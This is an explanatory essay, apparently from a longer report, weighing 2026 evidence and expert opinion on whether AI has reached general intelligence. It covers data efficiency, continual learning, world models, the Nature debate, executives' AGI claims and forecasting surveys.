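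In the same month as the Riemann proof, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint proposing a quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. The theory may be right, but no proof checker or existing experiment can show whether it is. VentureBeat described it as unverified and actively contested.

Still, a checker does not fully explain the mathematical results. Lean can confirm a lemma, but not whether it will be useful three weeks later. By Alpöge's account, Claude made many of the choices about which ideas to combine and which to drop. That is some evidence of judgement that might carry over to other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

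The Riemann proof is very strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only recombine answers they have seen, but much weaker evidence that they can tell good work from bad where no test exists. OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts could be used to measure that ability within mathematics. The model could state its confidence in each one before anyone checks it, and mathematicians could then count how many of the results it was sure about are correct.

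## Comparisons with human learning

Some researchers who built modern AI think it lacks something that more scaling will not provide. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, says people learn far more from each example than models do. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, object that models stop learning once they are trained. Yann LeCun thinks a machine can learn too little from text about how the physical world responds to its actions. All four have unusual expertise, but they also have a stake in the argument because they are now working on alternatives.

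### How much a child hears

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 7 million words a year, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

Comparing the totals alone is unfair, because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and several programming languages, which few twelve-year-olds know. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting the text and testing mainly language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category.

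One of the tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. An invented example is "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries. The top model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%.

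The models did much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first "is", would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which children hardly ever say. But models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not learn to prefer the correct rule. On a newer test of question formation, a GPT-2 model did barely better than guessing, even after training on 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues estimate that a child has heard about that many words by the age of five, when children handle syntax much as adults do.

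The competition's current rules give models an advantage over children by allowing ten passes over the text. A model can therefore process a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once. But entrants work on university budgets, which limits their models. The organisers' own main model has only about 120 million parameters, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. These results don't show how well a large company could do with the same 100 million words.

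Better design has already closed part of the gap between models and people in how much text they need to learn from. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models in the first BabyLM challenge, which used an improved transformer, outperformed Llama 2 on the competition's tests, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on trillions of words. Some of the inefficiency therefore comes from how companies train models, as they have had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful.

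### Whether people are simply better learners

Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. He also described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when he points that out, it brings back the first.

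One reply is that people have had far more training than the number of words they encounter would suggest, because much of it happened through evolution before they were born. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He does not think it explains how people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people learn those quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better general method of learning.

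The size of the human genome gives some support to Sutskever's view, which is roughly that LLMs lack a very good learning procedure. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, while a trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes. It is too small to hold anything like a trained LLM, but evolution could have stored a very good learning procedure in it. Sutskever says he has ideas about how to build such a procedure but will not discuss them. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

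Another reply is that children see, touch and hear things while they learn to talk. BabyLM tried to test a small part of this by letting entrants train on captioned pictures as well as text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the entries beat the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence against the idea, since the category attracted only one entry in 2025 and a separate workshop paper did report beating those models. Captioned pictures are also a poor substitute for what a child sees, touches and hears. Better evidence against the idea is that children born blind still learn to speak fluently.

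Another reply is that models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Worked examples greatly improved GPT-4's addition in base 9, and GPT-6 Astra figured out unfamiliar games as it played them. But models acquire this ability only after a great deal of training. Charpentier and colleagues found that it does not reliably emerge at BabyLM's scale, and they cite earlier work in which the circuits it needs formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is more than twenty times what a talkative family says to a child in twelve years.

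A model that needed a huge amount of data for pretraining can still learn new tasks quickly afterwards. The amount of data hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the finished model can reason about a new problem. It matters much more for subjects where little text exists and nobody can check answers automatically, such as a rare disease or one company's unwritten way of working. It also counts heavily against LLMs under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills.

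Sutskever told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. Models' results in mathematics the following year make that look too pessimistic, unless new ideas rather than scale produced them. OpenAI's account of its base models does not settle which was responsible.

### Why a finished model stops learning

A company could keep adjusting a model's weights while customers use it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material damages what it learned earlier.

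A network with two weights shows how learning a new example can overwrite an old one. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and it has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. In a new example, (1, 0) should give 3. Training on that example alone changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and eventually raises it to 3. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both examples, but to find them, the network would have had to train on the old example alongside the new one.

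Many skills share an LLM's billions of weights, and nobody can replay all of its pretraining data after every conversation. Companies also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. The same model serves a huge number of customers, private information from one customer might leak to another, and each change could invalidate earlier safety testing.

The model keeps new information in its context window, and the harness can save notes to a file and load them into later conversations. This works well for facts, such as a customer's name or the layout of a program, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Even with good notes, the model has to reread them in each new conversation, including the ones about its earlier mistakes.

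Tworek said that models have no very good mechanism to update their beliefs and knowledge after failing, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He regards this as a barrier to AGI, and would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. Reasoning models do notice errors and try again within one chain of thought, so his point is strongest for lessons that must last beyond that chain.

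### Sutton's case against starting from LLMs

Sutton argued in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. An animal can compare its prediction with the result and correct itself. In Sutton's view, an LLM has no goal, so it gets no feedback during normal use on whether it said the right thing.

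This describes pretraining better than it describes a reasoning model, which earns a reward for a correct proof or a working program. When Patel raised the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics involves computing consequences from known rules, while a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience.

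Patel then asked why an LLM could not be the starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton conceded that nothing rules it out in principle. He objected on historical grounds that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to become attached to it, and that methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs. This does not show that an LLM cannot reach AGI first, though it may be a sound prediction about the next twenty years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects LLMs to reach AGI first and their successors to follow Sutton's approach.

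By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His method gives each weight its own learning rate, so most of the network barely changes when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding units with random weights to restore the variety that a network loses during long training. Javed thinks these algorithms would work for LLMs, but only if a company used them to train a new model from the beginning. That would be very expensive, but it would not necessarily require changing the transformer.

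### Attempts to let models keep learning

The coding company Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Cursor already retrains Tab on which suggestions people accept. It reported in September 2025 that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient because it pools data from many users, so someone who wants to teach the model a personal preference has to compete with everyone else.

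According to Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel has suggested letting a model decide when to retrain on something, much as it decides when to run a program. Researchers at MIT tried something similar in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote study notes, trained on them, and answered questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. The model got 47.0% of the questions right, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But it began to forget earlier passages as it studied more of them.

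A Meta team made more progress on forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). The team added a large table of memory entries to a small transformer and changed only the few entries the model used most for each new fact. When the model learned a set of new facts through ordinary finetuning, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With the memory table, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

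These results make it likely that some addition to present models can reduce forgetting. But they come from small models learning facts, which is much easier than learning a job. Patel guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes useful after about six months. None of the experiments tested whether a model could keep improving at one job for that long.

Fixed weights evidently do not prevent difficult reasoning, given Claude's contribution to a proof that took about six weeks. They are a greater handicap in jobs that depend mostly on experience with particular colleagues, customers and equipment. Whether a model with fixed weights can count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. Fixed weights count against a model under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which includes long-term memory. Sutskever says that even humans are not AGIs, because they lack a huge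 amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, wants to build machines around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the machine takes a given action. He has also argued that errors accumulate as an LLM writes, but the case for world models does not depend on that.

His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder, E, turns what a camera sees at time t into a summary:

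sₜ = E(xₜ)

A predictor, P, then estimates the next summary from the present one and an action aₜ:

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Training reduces the difference between this estimate and E(xₜ₊₁), the summary of the next camera image. The summary can leave out details such as the movement of leaves behind a car, which a model that predicts every pixel would waste computation on. Training also has to stop the encoder from giving every image the same summary, because the predictions would then always be correct but would contain no information about the images.

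To plan, the machine summarises a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result comes closest to that summary. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

Meta trained its 2025 model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that it could learn the effects of actions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how a robot using the model could move objects it had not seen before. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up such objects and putting them in the right place.

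That is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but a child would find the task easy. The model also needed far more data than a child does. A four-year-old has been awake for perhaps 17,500 hours, and the model watched nearly sixty times as much, a million hours. A world model may be a better way to learn about objects without solving the problem of data efficiency.

### The teenager and the robot car

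When Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, El Cronista reported, LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, plus billions in simulation.

The comparison overstates the teenager's advantage. Most of Waymo's miles came from carrying passengers, so they do not measure how much practice its system needed. The teenager has also spent 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. After 20 hours of practice, a teenager can drive, but not yet safely. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles found that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious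 injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. LeCun is still right that no company has a car that can drive everywhere a person can.

Self-driving technology and chatbots are less distinct than LeCun's remark suggests, although Waymo's cars are not run by a chatbot. In 2024 Waymo built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's Gemini. It output the car's planned route as text and achieved leading results on nuScenes, a test that compares a model's plans with recorded human driving. But it was slow to run, could take in only a few camera frames, and did not use laser or radar sensors.

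Robots offer more direct evidence. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds its controllers by taking models trained on images and language and training them to produce movements. In November 2025 it trained one of these models, π*0.6, on its own practice and on human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the robot then finished more than twice as much work in a given time and failed roughly half as often. So a model that began with text and pictures can improve through physical experience, at least on a few tasks with people supervising.

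LeCun's supporters think the gap also affects office work. A manager launching a product in a new market has to predict the results of many steps, and Transformer reports that believers in world models blame LLMs' unreliability at long tasks on a poor grasp of cause and effect. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of its world and planned with it in board games and Atari in 2019, although Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of such a system. Astra also wrote programs that predicted how its game worlds would behave. Javed's narrower claim, that existing systems do not plan with abstractions they discovered themselves, is more defensible. Even that is debatable after Astra, though its worlds were small and followed fixed rules.

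LLMs can do advanced mathematics despite their poor physical skill, and the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure do not include movement. But poor physical skill excludes LLMs from a large share of paid work, which matters under OpenAI's definition of AGI. Closing the gap may not require abandoning the transformer, because V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. LeCun's proposal mainly changes what the network learns to predict and what data it learns from. Its success would show that predicting text was not enough, but would be much weaker evidence against the transformer.

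## Expert opinion and claims that AGI has arrived

LeCun's example of the teenage driver implies that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do whatever an ordinary person can. Four professors at the University of California San Diego consider this standard too demanding. They argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that current LLMs already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. *Nature* published the article in February as an invited comment, a form of opinion piece. In September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made similar claims about a single model, GPT-6 Astra.

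### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each field. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates. They do not require a machine to be perfect or master every subject, since no person does either, or to think the way a brain does.

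Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's test demands. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues argued that the best LLMs had already reached the first two tiers.

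Claude has since moved some way into the superhuman tier by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The argument is shakier for the expert tier, because an olympiad medal is much easier to verify than competent practical reasoning. The agents whose machine-learning research the original authors rejected had plenty of technical skill.

Concluding that a machine is intelligent because it performs well is an inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They think the same rule should apply to machines.

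The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that this leaves out relevant information. A gigantic table listing a reply to every possible typed message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that the answer came from a human brain and not from a hidden phone. Maudlin compared this to recognising fruit in a grocer's shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not for someone who has learned that people are making convincing fakes.

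Maudlin is right that the same answer can be weaker evidence from a machine than from a person, because more processes could have produced it. But researchers now have evidence beyond the answers. Circuit tracing showed a model working out an intermediate step, and Astra wrote programs that predicted how unfamiliar games would behave, neither of which a table of stored replies can explain. Maudlin also wants the process to be "appropriately similar" to ours, but he concedes that nobody understands how ours works, so it is hard to see how any machine could pass or fail that condition at present.

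Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that inferring intelligence from an LLM's text is circular, because engineers build LLMs to produce text that looks intelligent and then cite that appearance as evidence. The objection is strong against claims that rest on how human the text seems. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges in a Turing test, choosing between GPT-4.5 and a person, took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which shows how little the test now measures. The objection is weaker against a proof that a computer has checked, because a persuasive tone doesn't affect the check. Salvaggio also concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

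### Their answers to objections

In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models need huge amounts of text by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but if each new game took the slower learner another ten years, most people would hesitate to call their abilities equal. Chollet's definition is about this difference in learning speed.

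They reply to the objection about hallucination that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can usually say what they don't know, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. Researchers could test this claim by asking professors and current models the same questions and comparing each answer's accuracy with the confidence stated beforehand.

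The article argues that general intelligence does not require a body, using the examples of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that the argument shifts from general intelligence to intelligence. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then including them follows from the definition and is not a bias towards humans. The alien would be intelligent but might not have general intelligence in that sense.

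Will Conner made a similar point about autonomy. Chen and colleagues compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner replied that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that they use the comparison to dismiss this idea without refuting it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a related slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", as though the terms meant the same thing.

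### Facts or definitions?

*Nature* later published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that high scores do not show general intelligence and that recent claims depend on weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term has always meant flexible, reliable competence that carries over to new situations. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had not seen before. The pigeons' success did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

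Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. Neither side denies that LLMs pass hard exams, solve some open problems and make ridiculous mistakes. Chen and colleagues count a system as AGI if it does well enough at enough things, even if it makes such mistakes, while their critics say that AGI must by definition be reliable.

However, the critics' appeal to history fits awkwardly with their complaint that researchers treat behaviour as decisive, because the Legg and Hutter definition they cite depends only on what an agent achieves. Marcus also co-authored a definition with Hendrycks and colleagues that relies on test results. That definition still supports his conclusion, since GPT-5 fell far short of full marks.

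There is also a factual disagreement about how well LLMs perform outside tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which small changes to the conditions made models unstable, and a comparison in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models kept giving confident ratings. The comparison is their best evidence because it includes human raters, although the work dates from 2025 and does not directly cover Astra.

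Their economic evidence is weaker. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. A forecast cannot show what today's models can do. They also mention that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but firms can fail to profit from a capable system for other reasons, such as not having reorganised their work around it.

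If the two sides reran the news experiment with current models and agreed on every result, they could settle their factual disagreement but might still disagree about whether to call the winner AGI.

### The announcements of 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when reporters asked OpenAI president Greg Brockman whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes a firmer statement, "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves.

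He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Spyglass quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He was already confident in the spring, before Astra, when he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" and that OpenAI had definitively answered the question, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

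Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that his post credited OpenAI's training run on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and promised 400,000 more. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called the site "the birthplace of AGI".

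It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). Yet The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he had recently dismissed as "made up" talk of a "singularity", a point after which AI improves too fast for people to follow. AGI, as he uses the term, apparently need not lead to runaway progress.

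According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why investors did not care.

Musk went further on 22 November, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He was replying to commentator Liv Boeree's joke about the proof, and did not name a model or offer evidence of his own.

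All three men have money at stake. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. OpenAI was moving towards a stock-market listing, according to a headline on the page of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery believed that AGI no longer had consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which would have removed one reason to avoid the word. Musk's interest is less clear, because his company competes with Anthropic and he was praising a result obtained with Claude, but excitement about AI helps anyone raising money to build it.

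### Astra against the proposed tests

Reports differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web writes that he used OpenAI's, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. That is looser than the charter's definition, which refers to economically valuable work. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found no particular definition, test or threshold in either man's statement, so on 10 September it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards.

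The comparison shows that much of the evidence concerns systems other than Astra. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on earlier GPT models. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it. Someone who credits "AI" with the achievements of every model is describing a system that nobody has built. A newer model can probably match an older one's success at conversation, but a stronger model's discovery does not show that Astra could do the same.

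Some proposed tests of AGI require a physical body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee, and Astra's benchmark scores don't show whether it could pass. OpenAI did report scores on two practical tests that need only a computer: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Both scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they were reported without a human score for comparison. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

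The society also included a list of ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote around the time of Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the tasks, in a post copied in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by citing these tasks after helping to write a different definition. The bet is older than the definition, which counts against that charge. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks go well beyond ordinary human ability. Three call for Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still have to manage one of those three to reach the required eight, so failing the bet would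 not show that a system was below human level.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys collect opinions from people who have no product to launch, but their questions vary widely. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published one in its 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute published another in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

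The table also includes two founders of Google DeepMind. Shane Legg's estimates come from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, except the newer figure, which comes from Inc. Russia. Demis Hassabis's estimates come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
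|---|---|---|---|
| 475 respondents to the AAAI, mostly academics | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current AI approaches yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| The institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | When will AI outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation? | 80% chance before 2100; median year 2050 if it happens by then |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | The same | Median year 2047, on the same condition |
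| Legg | Before and in November 2026 | Will minimal AGI exist by 2028? | 50%, then 65% |
| Hassabis | December 2025, May 2026 and later in 2026 | When will AGI arrive? | In five to ten years, then around 2030, then 2028 or 2029 |

The AAAI question was about method, not timing, so the result does not show that experts think AGI is far away, though it is often read that way. A researcher who gives scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2035, and new methods another 40%, would tell the AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work but still consider AGI by 2035 as likely as not. Another might be certain that scaling will work but expect it to take fifty years. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. When the AAAI published its report, reasoning models had been on sale for about six months, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of pretraining.

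The institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combined with the 80% chance that it does, this implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Legg's much higher forecast, 65% by 2028, is for a minimal AGI that only has to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while the institute's definition requires AGI to beat nearly all professionals at their own jobs. The experts also answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn.

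Legg's revision is modest. It raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9, so he treated the new evidence as not quite twice as likely if minimal AGI is close as if it is not. He may also have allowed slightly for the time that had passed without it. Inc. Russia connects the change with scientific results from November, many of which nobody had independently confirmed. That connection is odd because Legg reserves exceptional feats, such as new scientific theories, for "full AGI", which he expected three to six years after minimal AGI. If models are managing some of those feats before minimal AGI, abilities are not arriving in the order he described.

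Hassabis moved his estimate of when AGI will arrive by several years in less than a year, and he acknowledges that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. He still names continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same shortcomings to Business Insider, comparing current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

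Averaging more people's predictions does not remove these difficulties. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* mentions a 2025 study of more than 8,000 predictions, some of which gave AGI about a 50% chance within a few decades. Such a collection mixes different meanings of AGI, and its older predictions predate recent models.

### Who has been wrong

Sceptics have often been wrong when they named a specific thing that language models would never do. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots could correctly answer a question about this. LeCun could reply that a correct answer does not show understanding, but he had chosen the example because he thought no text explained it.

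Professional forecasters made similar errors about benchmarks. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that level in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Terence Tao's date of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was also wrong, although he is an enthusiastic user of AI.

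Enthusiasts have more often been wrong about when general intelligence would arrive. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. At the end of 2025, the leading models still could not learn from experience and retain what they learned, which every healthy adult can do.

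*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his team published in April 2025, predicted that AI would code fully autonomously in 2027. In January 2026 they moved that date to the early 2030s and predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). They changed their forecast before the original date had passed, so it is not yet a failed prediction. The deadline for Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher, March 2028, has not passed either, and he has said that OpenAI may "totally fail" to reach it.

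These examples are too few and too memorable to show which camp is wrong more often, but the two kinds of error are compatible. Models have learned to do well-defined tasks sooner than most people expected, while the general, dependable competence that the word AGI suggests has repeatedly taken longer than its promoters said. A forecaster who noticed only the first pattern would expect AGI too soon, and one who noticed only the second would underestimate progress on well-defined tasks.

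### What opinion adds to the evidence

Most of the opinions of autumn 2026 were reactions to the same few published results, so counting them adds little evidence beyond those results. Huang's post adds almost none. Its likelihood ratio in the earlier formula is close to 1, because he would probably have praised Astra in similar terms whether or not it was generally intelligent. He had already declared AGI once for a different reason, and he profits if people believe it.

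Testimony is more valuable when it contains information that outsiders lack or goes against the speaker's interest. On the day of Huang's post, Pachocki published his call for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. He has seen models that the public has not, and a slowdown would cost OpenAI money. However, warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also help advertise it.

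Specialists' surprise also helps non-specialists understand how difficult a problem had seemed for AI. A reader who cannot follow the Riemann proof can still learn from Tao's forecast how far beyond AI's reach the problem had seemed.

Expert judgement matters most where no test exists yet, for example on whether continual learning needs a modest addition to present models or a new design. It is easier to use when the expert also says what would count as success, as Legg has done for minimal AGI. Once a system had passed tests of every typical human cognitive task, he would give teams of people full access to it and let them search for months for something ordinary that it could not do.
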